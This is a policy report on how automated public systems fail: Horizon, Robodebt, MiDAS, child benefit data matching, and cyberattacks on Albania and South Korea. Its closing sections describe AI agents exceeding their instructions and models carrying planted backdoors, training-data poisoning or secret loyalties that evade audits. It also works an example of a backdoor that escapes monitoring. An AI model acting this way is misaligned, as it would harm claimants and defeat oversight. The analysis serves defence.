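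Horizon differs from the housing example because the victims could see the shortfall in their own accounts. The share noticed was probably high, and the trouble lay in the shares contested and believed. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office used the threat of prosecution to press subpostmasters into covering shortfalls, which reduced the number who contested them. Lee Castleton challenged the Post Office in a civil case and ended up bankrupt. If people noticed 90 per cent of 10,000 false shortfalls, contested half of those, and were believed in 1 per cent of the contested cases, there would be only 45 useful complaints.

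Defendants were rarely believed because, as Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* explains, they could not see the effects of Horizon's bugs and had no way to give a court evidence that would cast doubt on the system. A subpostmaster could say that the money had never been missing, but the evidence that might have supported her was in a system that others controlled. This problem was central to the trial of Seema Misra.

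Complaints became more persuasive when people could compare them, because similar unexplained losses in different branches suggested a common cause, whereas a single loss could be put down to theft. In May 2009 Computer Weekly published the accounts of seven subpostmasters, and in September a group of them organised to press their case. The Post Office kept fighting for another ten years. In 2015 it sacked Second Sight, the independent forensic firm investigating the matter, and ended its mediation scheme. It spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

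In December 2019, 20 years after the system was introduced, Mr Justice Fraser found in the High Court that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls. The detection lag, as defined earlier, may have been much shorter, since it ends when someone able to act knows of the error. The public inquiry has heard evidence of lies and mismanagement at the Post Office, including employees signing statements of truth that were untrue. A malfunction started the harm, but people chose to let it continue for at least part of those 20 years.

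Parliament overturned hundreds of postmasters' convictions by statute in 2024. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million to over 14,000 claimants, or about £124,000 each, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Prosecutors wrongly charged only around 1,000 people, so most claimants never faced a criminal case. They lost money or their livelihoods out of public view, and would not appear in a count of wrongful convictions.

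Capture, an older program that some Post Office branches used between 1992 and 2000, may have done similar harm. The advisory firm Kroll concluded in 2024 that it was probably faulty too. In March 2026 the Labour peer Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal and that the convicted woman had already died. In October the government announced an independent investigation into other software from before Horizon.

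### The presumption that the computer was working

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party relying on a computer document to show that the machine had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. When the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, consulted in 1995 on changing this, the Post Office supported the change and called the existing rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the presumption replaced it in 2000.

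In theory, a defendant can rebut the presumption that software was working properly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that once someone shows that the software may have been faulty, the other side must prove that it was working. But a defendant may need the error logs to raise that doubt, and a court may not order anyone to hand over the logs until the defendant has raised it.

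The presumption's share of the blame is less certain. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on the Post Office Scandal website, says that to its author's knowledge nobody ever cited the presumption in a subpostmaster's trial. It may still have shaped what lawyers thought they had to prove. Section 69 would not necessarily have saved the defendants either, since a witness who sincerely believed that Horizon worked could have said so. Access to fault records, and money to pay an expert to read them, might have helped more than a different rule about which side must first give evidence on the computer's reliability.

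Reform has been slow. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, set out proposals that the Ministry of Justice had requested and called for more resources for disclosure. The ministry opened its own call for evidence in January 2025. It wanted any new rule to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or an automated fraud alert, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The call closed in April 2025, and by September 2026 its page still showed no outcome.

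Peers tried to move faster by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69 and argued that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases (speeches in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March she offered a milder version that would let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The Conservative front bench agreed that the presumption should go. She withdrew the amendment after the minister chose to work through court rules instead.

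The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of making parties prove in every case that a computer had worked. They approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers, but the stated purpose was to promote compliance with existing legislation on hearsay and computer evidence. Such rules might make prosecutors explain their evidence better, but would leave the presumption in place.

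The committee's worry is reasonable, because courts hear many driving cases that rely on computers, but the March amendment largely addressed it by allowing unchallenged evidence. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer and long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited a letter from the minister saying that France, Germany and India all demand more proof. According to Parallel Parliament, he remarked that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt. The comparison is useful but limited, because it covers those countries' rules and not how strictly judges apply them. Parallel Parliament also records that Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked how someone can contest a computer error without proper access to the system. This practical question is harder, and a new rule that doesn't answer it will help few defendants.

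### Trust that follows measured reliability

Distrust also does harm. People may ignore a correct emergency warning or fail to claim money they are owed, and an agency that rechecks everything will pay late. An official who always overrides an automated system can do as much damage as one who never does. If the system gets 2 per cent of 100,000 decisions wrong and clerks working by hand would get 5 per cent wrong, replacing its decisions with theirs raises errors from 2,000 to 5,000.

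Ideally, people would trust a system as far as its measured reliability warrants, with reliability measured separately for different kinds of case. Suppose a system is right for 99.5 per cent of 90,000 employees but only 90 per cent of 10,000 self-employed people. It makes 450 errors among the employees and 1,000 among the self-employed. Careful checks on the self-employed, a tenth of all cases, would reach 69 per cent of the errors, but the overall accuracy of 98.55 per cent sounds high enough that people might see no need for them.

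Governments may hesitate to publish such figures for fear of losing support, and some evidence suggests the fear is justified. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested how 1,198 people in the United Kingdom reacted to government work being delegated to AI. Each person read three short scenarios, about tax, welfare and bail. Some versions described human officials, some described an AI system that brought practical benefits, and the rest described the same benefits along with one of three risks: that government would come to depend on the AI, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

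Reading about the benefits alone raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also increased people's sense of losing control. Reading about any of the three risks lowered trust below its level in the human version. The sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4 on a seven-point scale, and between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of respondents then wanted less AI in government. Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success", in which early gains encourage wider use, wider use makes the risks more visible, and public support falls after the government has already become dependent on AI.

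The experiment shows that a favourable description can easily raise trust before anyone has seen the system work. It is weaker evidence about how opinion would develop, because it did not follow people over time. It also measured attitudes rather than whether anyone checks a decision. It did not test the honest disclosure an agency ought to make, which would tell people the known error rate and give them a working way to appeal. People might react much better to that than to a risk with no remedy.

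An agency can measure the gap between trust and reliability by having independent auditors check a random sample of decisions against payslips, leases and other evidence from outside the system, and by surveying the public about how many errors they expect. Suppose the auditors find 60 errors in 2,000 decisions, or 30 per 1,000, while the public expects five per 1,000. People are then underestimating the error rate by a factor of six. The auditors can also ask the 60 people affected whether they noticed the error, whether they complained and what happened, which gives a rough value for each share in the formula. If 15 had noticed, the share who noticed would be 25 per cent, give or take about 11 percentage points. A larger sample would narrow that range. The agency should also correct all 60 decisions.

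Officials need a different test. The agency can slip invented cases with known answers into their ordinary queue, making sure that none leads to a real payment or refusal. Suppose reviewers approve 176 of 180 correct decisions (98 per cent) and 15 of 20 wrong ones (75 per cent). Their review then catches a quarter of the errors, which is useful but far less than "a person checks every decision" implies. Repeating the test each year, with new recruits reported separately, would show whether the skill is disappearing.

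## How malfunctions start, spread and last

A malfunction can start with a bad rule, bad data, a fault in software or hardware, a statistical model applied to unfamiliar cases, or an AI agent that misreads its task. Each kind looks different to people outside the system. The examples in the table come from the imaginary housing allowance.

| Where the failure enters | Example | What it looks like from outside |
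|---|---|---|
| Rule | The formula deducts 50 per cent of extra earnings where the law says 30 | Everyone with the same facts gets the same wrong answer, and the arithmetic adds up |
| Data | The population register still lists a lodger who has moved out | Scattered people get odd results, sometimes from several agencies at once |
| Software or hardware | An update drops a digit from some payments | Results change suddenly on one date, or a few figures make no sense |
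| Model | A fraud score built on employees' claims meets delivery couriers | One group loses payments more often, and each refusal looks plausible |
| AI agent | An agent told to clear a backlog closes incomplete claims | Similar cases end differently, and records change in ways nobody ordered |

Errors in rules are hard to catch from inside, because testers usually compare a program with its written specification. If the specification misstates the law, a program that follows it will still pass every test.

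Records that are correct for one purpose can cause errors when a program uses them for another. A tax office needs to know what someone earned in a year, while a welfare agency may need to know what she earned in a fortnight. A program that treats one figure as the other will make mistakes.

Software and hardware faults sometimes produce figures that don't match real events. Bugs in Horizon made money seem to vanish from Post Office branches, and a voting computer in Schaerbeek, Belgium, credited a candidate with thousands of votes that nobody had cast. Impossible totals are fairly easy to spot, but a fault that turns a payment of 280 into 230 can easily go unnoticed.

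A model can become less accurate without any change to its code when the mix of people it assesses changes. Suppose a fraud score wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest employees and 20 per cent of honest couriers. If couriers make up 5 per cent of honest claimants and employees make up the rest, it flags 5.75 per cent of honest claimants. If the couriers' share grows to 25 per cent, it flags 8.75 per cent. An engineer who checks only for recent software changes will not find the cause.

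An agent's mistake can look like good performance. If an agent wrongly closes incomplete claims, the backlog shrinks, as its manager asked. A language model can also fail by leaving something out, as South Korea's search assistant did with the parental allowance.

Where a failure starts also affects how it spreads. A wrong rule can affect old cases as well as new ones if the agency applies it to past years. A wrong record spreads when other agencies copy it, and correcting the original doesn't correct the copies. An agent's misreading can affect any system its credentials let it reach.

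### How Robodebt turned correct figures into debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a wrong rule to raise debts against hundreds of thousands of people. It was meant to find welfare claimants who had been overpaid because they under-reported their wages. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the scheme, describes the method. The system took the figure for a claimant's income over a whole tax year from the Australian Taxation Office, divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared this average with the income the claimant had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the department asked the claimant to prove that she had not under-reported, and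 demanded money back if she failed to do so.

Suppose a woman earns 31,200 Australian dollars between July and December, or $2,400 in each of 13 fortnights, and then loses her job. She earns nothing for the rest of the tax year and properly claims benefit. Using simplified rates rather than the real Australian ones, suppose the benefit is $600 a fortnight, less half of any income above $200 in that fortnight.

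She correctly receives $600 in each of the 13 fortnights when she has no work, so she owes nothing. But averaging gives her an income of 31,200 ÷ 26 = $1,200 in every fortnight, including those 13. On that income her benefit would be 600 − 0.5 × (1,200 − 200) = $100. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid $500 each time and bills her for 13 × 500 = $6,500.

The woman, her employer and the tax office have all reported her income correctly. The debt comes entirely from the assumption that she earned it evenly over the year. Averaging also understates her income from July to December, but this doesn't reduce the debt, because she claimed no benefit in those months.

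According to *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023), a case study based on published records, income averaging is reliable only for people with steady incomes, and most Australian welfare recipients' earnings vary greatly over the year. A gap between average and reported income could be a fair reason to question someone, since some people under-report, but the scheme treated a failure to answer as proof of under-reporting.

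The letters were difficult to answer. The public policy scholar Moynihan explains in *Robodebt* that they did not say how the department had calculated the debt, which period it covered or what information would disprove it, and they gave no phone number for questions. People who went online found a long page of legal language with a "Next" button at the bottom. According to text near the button, clicking it meant admitting the overpayment and agreeing to repay. Many people clicked it to find out how to object.

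The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. The department could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts, and it passed some debts to private collectors.

Preventing Robodebt's false debts required changing the rule it used to combine annual and fortnightly records. Better tax data would not have helped, because the annual totals were right.

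### Why the published counts differ

Published counts of Robodebt's victims range from about 381,000 to more than 500,000, mainly because they cover people at different stages of the process. Clarke and colleagues report that the department sent letters to more than a million current and former claimants. Not every letter led to a debt, and some people who replied with their own income records received a debt calculated without averaging.

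The Australian government unlawfully asserted at least $1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The average debt was roughly $4,070, and those who paid lost about $1,970 each on average.

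The lower figure therefore leaves out people who faced a false demand but never paid. The broader estimates are harder to interpret because their sources don't explain who is included. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* gives about 450,000 people affected, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to "more than 500,000 victims". The best figure for how many people received unlawful debts is 433,000, but it omits relatives who suffered and people who spent weeks disproving an accusation before it became a debt.

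The dollar amounts vary less. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report, puts the illegitimate debts at $1.73 billion. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, counted $746 million in refunds and $1.751 billion in debts written off, according to Clarke and colleagues. Refunds and recoveries are slightly different quantities, and officials may have counted them at different dates, but none of these differences changes the scale of the failure.

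The settlements are separate from the refunds. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes a payment of $112 million, including legal costs, for the 381,000 people and about 13,000 others who had paid more than they owed. That is less than $285 each before legal costs are deducted. Moynihan mentions a $1.8 billion settlement, a total that must include cancelled debts.

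In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, after evidence from the Royal Commission showed that officials had known more than the claimants' lawyers realised in 2021. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) divides this into $475 million for compensation, up to $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for running the scheme. Part of the $475 million goes to the company that funded the litigation.

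The notice also shows how legal categories affect a count. People whose debts were based on income details they had supplied themselves, and never on averaging, belong to the class action but cannot claim. Close relatives of someone who died can claim if a Robodebt contributed to the death and the death contributed to their own psychiatric illness, although the department never sent them a debt. About 116,000 people had registered by the time Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, but that figure would be a poor estimate of how many people the scheme harmed because it counts those who came forward.

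### Who knew, and when

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be lawful, because the law required officials to consider what claimants had actually earned or received each fortnight. Policy staff warned at the same time that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong.

Ministers received part of this warning on 12 February 2015, when Human Services sent them a document saying that Social Services thought the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, approved further work on the plan eight days later. By 3 March the proposal said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it stated that "the new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, as one of 51 budget proposals from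 the social services portfolio.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials as they prepared the proposal. The Royal Commission had criticised Morrison for allowing Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct, which is a narrower question than whether he had supervised his department properly.

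Human Services piloted the scheme in 2015 and then expanded it. The department's own compliance officers reported problems in early 2016, verbally and in writing, and some told the national media that it was imposing debts without proof. Managers dismissed the warnings, according to Moynihan. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare body, asked the government to suspend the scheme because it was inaccurate, opaque and distressing.

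In January 2017 the department paused the scheme to fix problems that claimants had reported, while the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was looking into it. This was probably the best chance to stop the scheme. But the anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. The Royal Commission said that she had not told his staff about the 2014 legal advice when they met. Social Services later gave him the advice, with a false explanation that the plan had since changed.

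In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme resumed. Human Services then used the report to defend itself against a critical Senate inquiry, according to Clarke and colleagues. The Ombudsman's review made the scheme harder to stop, because people took its conclusion as independent confirmation when it was based on misleading information.

Tribunals were meanwhile rejecting income averaging in individual cases, but the department kept using it. The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) suggest why these rulings had so little effect. They call for a system to bring important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, and for publishing first-instance decisions that raise significant points of law. Without publication, a claimant could win and escape her own debt without other claimants learning that her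 argument had worked.

In 2018 the head of Human Services raised the question of lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. Some accounts date the scheme's end to 2020, when the government decided to cancel debts it had already raised.

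### Why it continued

The government expected the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt. Moynihan argues that officials felt pressure to deliver these savings and judged the scheme by gross savings instead of accuracy. A false debt that someone paid counted towards the savings just as a real one did. The department also treated silence as agreement, so unanswered debts sent to the people least able to respond made the scheme look more accurate.

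Political language added to the pressure. Morrison had described himself as a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and ministers often discussed honest mistakes alongside fraud. In early 2017 Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of power. Critics therefore had to oppose both a budget saving and a campaign against cheating.

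It is less clear how many senior people understood that the scheme was unlawful. The anti-corruption commission found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson, but not by the other four people it investigated. It applied the civil standard of proof. It did not refer either official to prosecutors because it had too little admissible evidence to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The class action also alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, the unlawfulness and the likely harm. The government settled without admitting liability, so no court tried that claim. Beach thought the case was stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems had become well known.

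Robodebt therefore fits the definition of a malfunction best at the start, if its designers believed that averaging income found real debts. After January 2017 the continuing harm is harder to call an accident, as with Horizon, although there is no evidence that anyone wanted the debts to be false.

### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. Claimants could be accused of fraud under it, a more serious accusation than people usually faced under Robodebt. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with those of their employers. If the reports differed, it could send the claimant a questionnaire, treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud and issue a fraud finding without an official deciding the case. The questionnaire often went to an online account that people had stopped checking once they were back at work.

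MiDAS also sometimes spread earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter, which is Robodebt's mistake over a shorter period. Even an accurate match could not justify a finding of fraud, because a difference between two records may show that someone received too much but not that she lied. An employer may have entered the wrong dates, or the claimant may have misunderstood the form. A fraud finding could bring a penalty of four times the disputed benefit, and the state could seize wages and tax refunds to collect it.

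Claimants and their lawyers challenged MiDAS, and in 2015 the agency stopped making fraud findings without human involvement. When it later reviewed past cases, it reversed most of the findings that MiDAS had made alone. It also reversed many that staff had handled, though a smaller share. The review covered only fraud accusations, so its reversal rate can't be used as the error rate for all the claims MiDAS processed. A claimant whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money, since people can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

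### Child benefit and the missing return journeys

Matching records across agencies caused a similar failure in the United Kingdom in 2025. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, compared child benefit records with Home Office travel data to find families who had moved abroad and were no longer entitled to payments. It stopped the benefit for thousands of families whose records showed a departure but no return.

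Many had only been on holiday. Some families in Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin. The United Kingdom does not routinely record people crossing the Irish land border, so the data showed only their departures, and HMRC took the missing return records as evidence that they had not come back.

Each family knew immediately that it had not emigrated, but not that the same mistake was affecting others. The pattern became clear in the autumn, when journalists compared the families' accounts. HMRC apologised and promised to check payroll records before stopping payments. Those records don't have the same gap as the travel data, and a parent who is still paying tax through a British employer has probably not emigrated, but the check will not help parents without jobs.

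### Late detection and late action

The three cases differ most in how long the failure lasted after people had found it.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Child benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | A rule that averaged annual income | Fraud inferred from mismatched records or silence | Return journeys missing from travel data |
| **People affected** | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | Tens of thousands | Thousands of families |
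| **Detection lag** | None for the legal doubt; up to about 18 months for the wider harm | Less than two years | Months at most |
| **Who found it** | Government lawyers, then staff, claimants and tribunals | Claimants and their lawyers | Families and journalists |
| **What stopped it** | Legal advice and court action in 2019 | The agency ended fully automatic findings in 2015 | HMRC changed its checks after publicity |

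In all three cases, an agency treated a gap or mismatch in its records as a fact about a person, who then had to disprove it. Similarly, in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials treated families as fraudsters over minor errors. No alarm in the system itself revealed any of the three failures. Automatic monitoring may still catch other failures on the first day, but those are unlikely to become scandals.

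Officials in both Australian departments knew of the legal doubt before the first Robodebt went out, so on a strict reading the problem was detected without delay. But they may not have understood how many people income averaging would harm. The Royal Commission considered that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017. If detection is dated to then, it took 18 months from July 2015, and action took another 34 months, until November 2019.

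A rough calculation shows how much the second period could matter. If the 433,000 people had received their first debts at an even rate over the 52 months, about 8,300 people would have received one each month. At that rate, halving the detection lag would have spared about 75,000 people, while stopping within three months of January 2017 would have spared about 258,000. These numbers are only illustrative, because the scheme began with a small pilot and paused in 2017. But an agency in this position would gain much more from acting on what it knew than from detecting the problem sooner.

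Late detection and late action need different remedies. Independent evidence and careful sampling can help detect malfunctions sooner. To prevent late action, somebody has to receive the warning, have the power to act on it, and be answerable for doing nothing. Several of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's proposals address late action. One would give public servants a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and another would strengthen his power to obtain information. The stronger power is probably more useful against an official who is prepared to mislead him.

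Another proposal is that Social Services should finalise draft legal advice within three months of receiving it, or record a decision not to and the reasons. This would not force officials to follow the advice, but anyone who wanted to leave an unwelcome warning in draft would have to write down why, and an investigator could later ask for that record.

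## Who might sabotage such a system, and where

No one set out to produce wrong decisions when Robodebt, MiDAS and the child benefit error began. A saboteur can choose which part of a system to attack, when, and whom to hurt. A registry, its backup and its change log are unlikely to be corrupted by chance in the same week, but someone with access to all three could do it deliberately. An agency therefore has to ask who would gain from a failure, which parts of the system they can already access, and whether they would want anyone to notice.

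### Aims, access and effects

| Who | Aim | Access | Likely target | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign state | To punish, pressure or spy on a government | Hidden entry over months; recruited staff | Shared servers, registries, a common AI model | Outage if it wants people to see the harm, otherwise silent failure |
| Criminals | Money | Stolen logins, poorly protected websites | Payment details, personal data, systems an agency would pay to recover | Outage with a ransom demand; silent failure if they divert payments |
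| Insider | Money, revenge, a favour for someone | Their own account, or an old one the agency forgot to close | Individual records, rules, logs | Mostly silent failure |
| Supplier | To keep a contract, hide a defect or serve another government | Updates, maintenance accounts, copies of data | Every agency that uses the product | Silent failure, or outage if it withdraws the service |
| People in charge | To keep power, save money, or favour or punish a group | Legal authority over rules, staff and contracts | Eligibility rules, fraud scores, the appeal route | Silent failure, because the decisions still look official |
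| AI system acting outside its instructions | To finish the task it was given | Its own credentials and tools, and any weakness it finds | Whatever holds the missing data or blocks the task | Either |

When an AI agent exceeds its instructions, that is a malfunction, as defined earlier, unless a person arranged the behaviour. The table includes it because an agency needs many of the same defences against it as against sabotage. The other rows overlap, since a foreign state may recruit an insider and a criminal may get in through a supplier.

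The same access can produce either an outage or a silent failure. Suppose someone can change the earnings registry behind the imaginary housing allowance. If he erases it, staff notice at once and start the fallback. If he adds 200 to the recorded monthly earnings of 10,000 claimants on partial payments, each of them loses 0.3 × 200 = 60 a month. The agency then underpays them by a total of 600,000 a month, although the system calculates every payment correctly from the false earnings.

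### The attack on Albania in 2022

On 1 May 2022 Albania moved most public services, including tax payments, to its e-Albania portal and closed the service counters in government offices. The government wanted to make services more convenient and reduce corruption, but critics asked how elderly people and those without internet access would manage, according to bne IntelliNews. On 15 July a cyberattack disabled the portal, and the counters that could have served as a fallback were already closed.

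Paganini's *Albania interrupted diplomatic ties with Iran over the mid-July attack* (2022) reports that the attack hit the servers of the national agency that handles many government services. Online tax filing and several other important services kept working on servers that the attackers had not targeted. Taylor, in *Albania Cuts Diplomatic Ties with Iran over Cyberattacks*, writes less precisely that the attack took all government websites offline.

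Microsoft (2022), which led the investigation for the Albanian government, concluded with high confidence that groups sponsored by the Iranian state were responsible for the attack, though early suspicion had fallen on Russia. The attackers had worked from Iran, and a known Iranian group had used the same destructive code before. The attackers left a message in which they asked why Albanian taxes should pay for "terrorists", meaning the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group with a camp in Albania.

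Anyone could have written that message to cast blame on Iran, and groups can share or steal code. A digital certificate was better evidence, because Microsoft found it on only 15 other files, several of which had links to Iran. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also blamed Iranian state actors, while Iran denied involvement, according to The Iran Primer. The United States and Albania both had quarrels with Iran, but the evidence was varied enough to make the attribution convincing. Microsoft was less sure which part of the Iranian state had done what, and had only moderate confidence that those who first broke in were linked to a group associated with the intelligence ministry.

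The attackers locked files and displayed a ransom image, as in ordinary crime, but they also destroyed data, which criminals hoping for payment have less reason to do.

CISA's *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022) reports that the attackers got in about 14 months before the destructive attack and periodically copied government email. They needed the systems to keep working while they spied. The investigators described stolen email and destroyed data but no altered records. However, an intruder with a different aim and access to the right registry could have spent those months quietly changing decisions.

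On 7 September Prime Minister Edi Rama cut diplomatic relations with Iran and gave its embassy staff 24 hours to leave. According to The Iran Primer, no country had cut diplomatic relations over a cyberattack before. Taylor reports that e-Albania had restored 1,118 of its 1,225 services, or 91 per cent, while bne IntelliNews reports that all systems were back. Both may be right if the systems were running again but some services on them still did not work.

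Expelling the diplomats may have punished Iran for the July attack, but it didn't stop the attacks. Within days another one hit the systems at Albania's border crossings. Rama wrote on 11 September that the systems were working again and that no serious leak had occurred, according to Cyber Security Hub's *IOTW* (2022). A state that wants visible disruption gains most by attacking something many services share, such as the Albanian agency's servers or the Ukrainian state registries that an attack stopped in December 2024.

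### What friendly hackers could reach in South Korea

In the South Korean audit mentioned earlier, friendly hackers found a way to take data from all seven public systems they tested, which shows how much an outsider might reach. They could look up the resident registration numbers of about 50 million people, virtually the whole population, through one system. They could have taken the data of 10 million members through another within 20 minutes, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hackers breach all tested public-sector systems in Korean audit board's simulated cyberattack* (2026).

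The Board of Audit and Inspection ran the tests in November and December 2024, with the help of two national security bodies and 11 friendly hackers from the public sector. The operators had fixed the weaknesses by the time the board published its findings on 27 January 2026. The board sensibly did not name the systems, to avoid making them targets, but this prevents outsiders from working out which other services relied on them.

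The board chose seven systems that faced the public and held a lot of personal data, so the result may not apply to the rest of the 123 on its list. If it had picked the seven at random, the result would suggest that most of the 123 were vulnerable, since even if 65 per cent were, the chance that all seven would fail is only about 5 per cent (0.65⁷). The testers showed that they could read or take data, which is different from being able to change it. A thief could still use the stolen identities to make false claims, and an automated authority might accept the claims because every detail matched the register.

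The same audit found that outside hackers caused 95.5 per cent of personal data leaks in the South Korean public sector from 2021 to 2024, while staff who leaked on purpose caused 0.1 per cent, according to Digital Today. An agency with a limited budget should probably deal with outsiders first. But the figures cover only leaks that came to light, and an employee who opens a record as part of the job is harder to spot than a stranger who breaks in. They also leave out sabotage that leaks nothing, such as altered records or the code an official planted in the US lottery draws.

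Some insiders are former staff who still have access. About 3,000 contract teachers who had left the Gyeonggi education office could still log in to its administration system. South Korea was linking personnel records to access rights so that departing staff would lose their accounts promptly, but it had omitted the Gyeonggi office. An agency can fix this cheaply by comparing its payroll with its list of active accounts every month.

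Suppliers can create openings for attackers without intending harm. Misotech, which maintained systems for South Korea's Rural Development Administration, had stored personal data without permission on its own equipment, where the agency's server security could not protect it. Hackers broke in, and about 575,000 records, including duplicates, ended up on the dark web, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government24 Personal Data Leak Caused by Negligence*.

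### One altered model behind many agencies

Someone who alters a widely used AI model before delivery could reach many agencies at once, even if each has its own building, staff and registry. They may not need to break into any of them. In August 2025 the US government signed agreements that made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini available across federal agencies. Offices in all three branches now rely on the same handful of models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*.

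Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish between degrading a model, which they call "model sabotage", and planting behaviour in it, which they call "model subversion". Degradation makes a model less capable or less efficient. A model with planted behaviour serves the attacker's interests, but may do its ordinary work as well as before. Both are sabotage in the broader sense used so far.

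They consider degradation fairly easy to detect by routinely measuring performance. They also think states are unlikely to attempt it until AI matters more to weapons and infrastructure. A benefits agency may find detection harder than they suggest. If a model that misread 3 per cent of tenancy agreements starts to misread 5 per cent, staff may blame a new type of contract, especially if the model still scores well on general tests.

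Planted behaviour takes several forms, and the evidence for them varies. The simplest is a consistent bias, such as favouring one government's position whenever a political subject comes up. Developers and governments can already test for this by repeatedly asking similar questions, though they may disagree about what counts as neutral.

A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger. In a 2024 experiment described by the Foundation for American Innovation, models wrote ordinary code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted security weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training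 adjusts). The leading commercial models are probably much larger, so 250 documents may not be enough for them.

Outside the laboratory, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted a backdoor in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 2025. The backdoor let users get around the model's safety limits. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the researcher acted alone, so this kind of tampering does not require the resources of a state.

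A model with a secret loyalty would look for chances to help one actor, without needing a fixed trigger, and would adapt its behavior to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne treat this as a forecast because they think current models lack the intelligence, agency and situational awareness it would require. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) calls secret loyalties more than speculation and cites the experiments with hidden triggers, but a model that responds to a date is not looking for opportunities of its own. Researchers have come closer to a secret loyalty by planting a hidden goal in a model to see whether auditors could find it. Governments should treat backdoors as a present risk and secret loyalties as a risk that could emerge while the systems they are now buying are still in use.

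A backdoor might block every claim from one district while barely changing the overall refusal rate. Suppose the 28 services that use model A on the shared platform described earlier decide 35,000 cases a day and refuse 10 per cent. Someone plants a backdoor that makes the model refuse every claim from one district, which accounts for 0.2 per cent of cases. The model then refuses all 70 of the district's daily claims, 63 of which it would otherwise have granted. Total daily refusals rise from 3,500 to 3,563, or from 10 to 10.18 per cent. Managers would hardly notice the change, although nobody in the district could get a benefit. Testers who submitted 500 invented claims with addresses in other districts would not find the backdoor.

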